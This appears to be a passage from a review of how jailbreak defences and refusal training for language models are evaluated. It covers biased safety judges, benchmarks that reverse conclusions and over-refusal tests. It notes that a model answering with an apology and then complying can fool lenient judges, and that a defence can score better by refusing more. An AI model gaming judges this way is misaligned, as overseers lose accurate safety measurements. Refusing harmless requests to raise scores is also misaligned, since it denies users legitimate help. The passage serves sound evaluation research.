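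Hu's team used the same judge, StrongREJECT, to select the diffusion prompts for training and to score the final attacks. If StrongREJECT wrongly flagged certain harmless answers, DAT could have learned to avoid those answers and gained an advantage in the test. Scoring the attacks again with a judge that played no part in training would show whether this happened.

Refusal training may also teach a model to use wording that judges favour. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently more reliable, and combining several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. MixAT and CAT both train the model to answer with an apology, so a judge with this bias could be too lenient on an answer that apologises and then complies.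 The 98% figure applies to judging which source is safer, so the effect on ordinary ASR could be much smaller.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion as well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1,840 prompts from four sources to test models fine-tuned on harmless data. On SORRY-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers after training on school mathematics than before. On 500 clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails, scored by the same judge, it gave more harmful answers after the training.

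They also compared Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, with SORRY-Bench's judge, which checks whether the model complied. As Llama-3.2-1B trained longer on ordinary instructions, its rate of harmful content fell while its compliance rate rose overall. A model can comply without causing harm, for example by giving only general safety information. If a test counts every such answer as a failure, a defence would score better by refusing more often.

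Over-refusal benchmarks have similar problems. Beyer and colleagues note that XSTest is small, and that some larger collections contain few difficult prompts or include ambiguous requests that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse. They recommend extending XSTest or using CoCoNot, a newer collection with 1,306 comparable examples. A larger test would take little compute, because measuring over-refusal usually requires only one answer per prompt.
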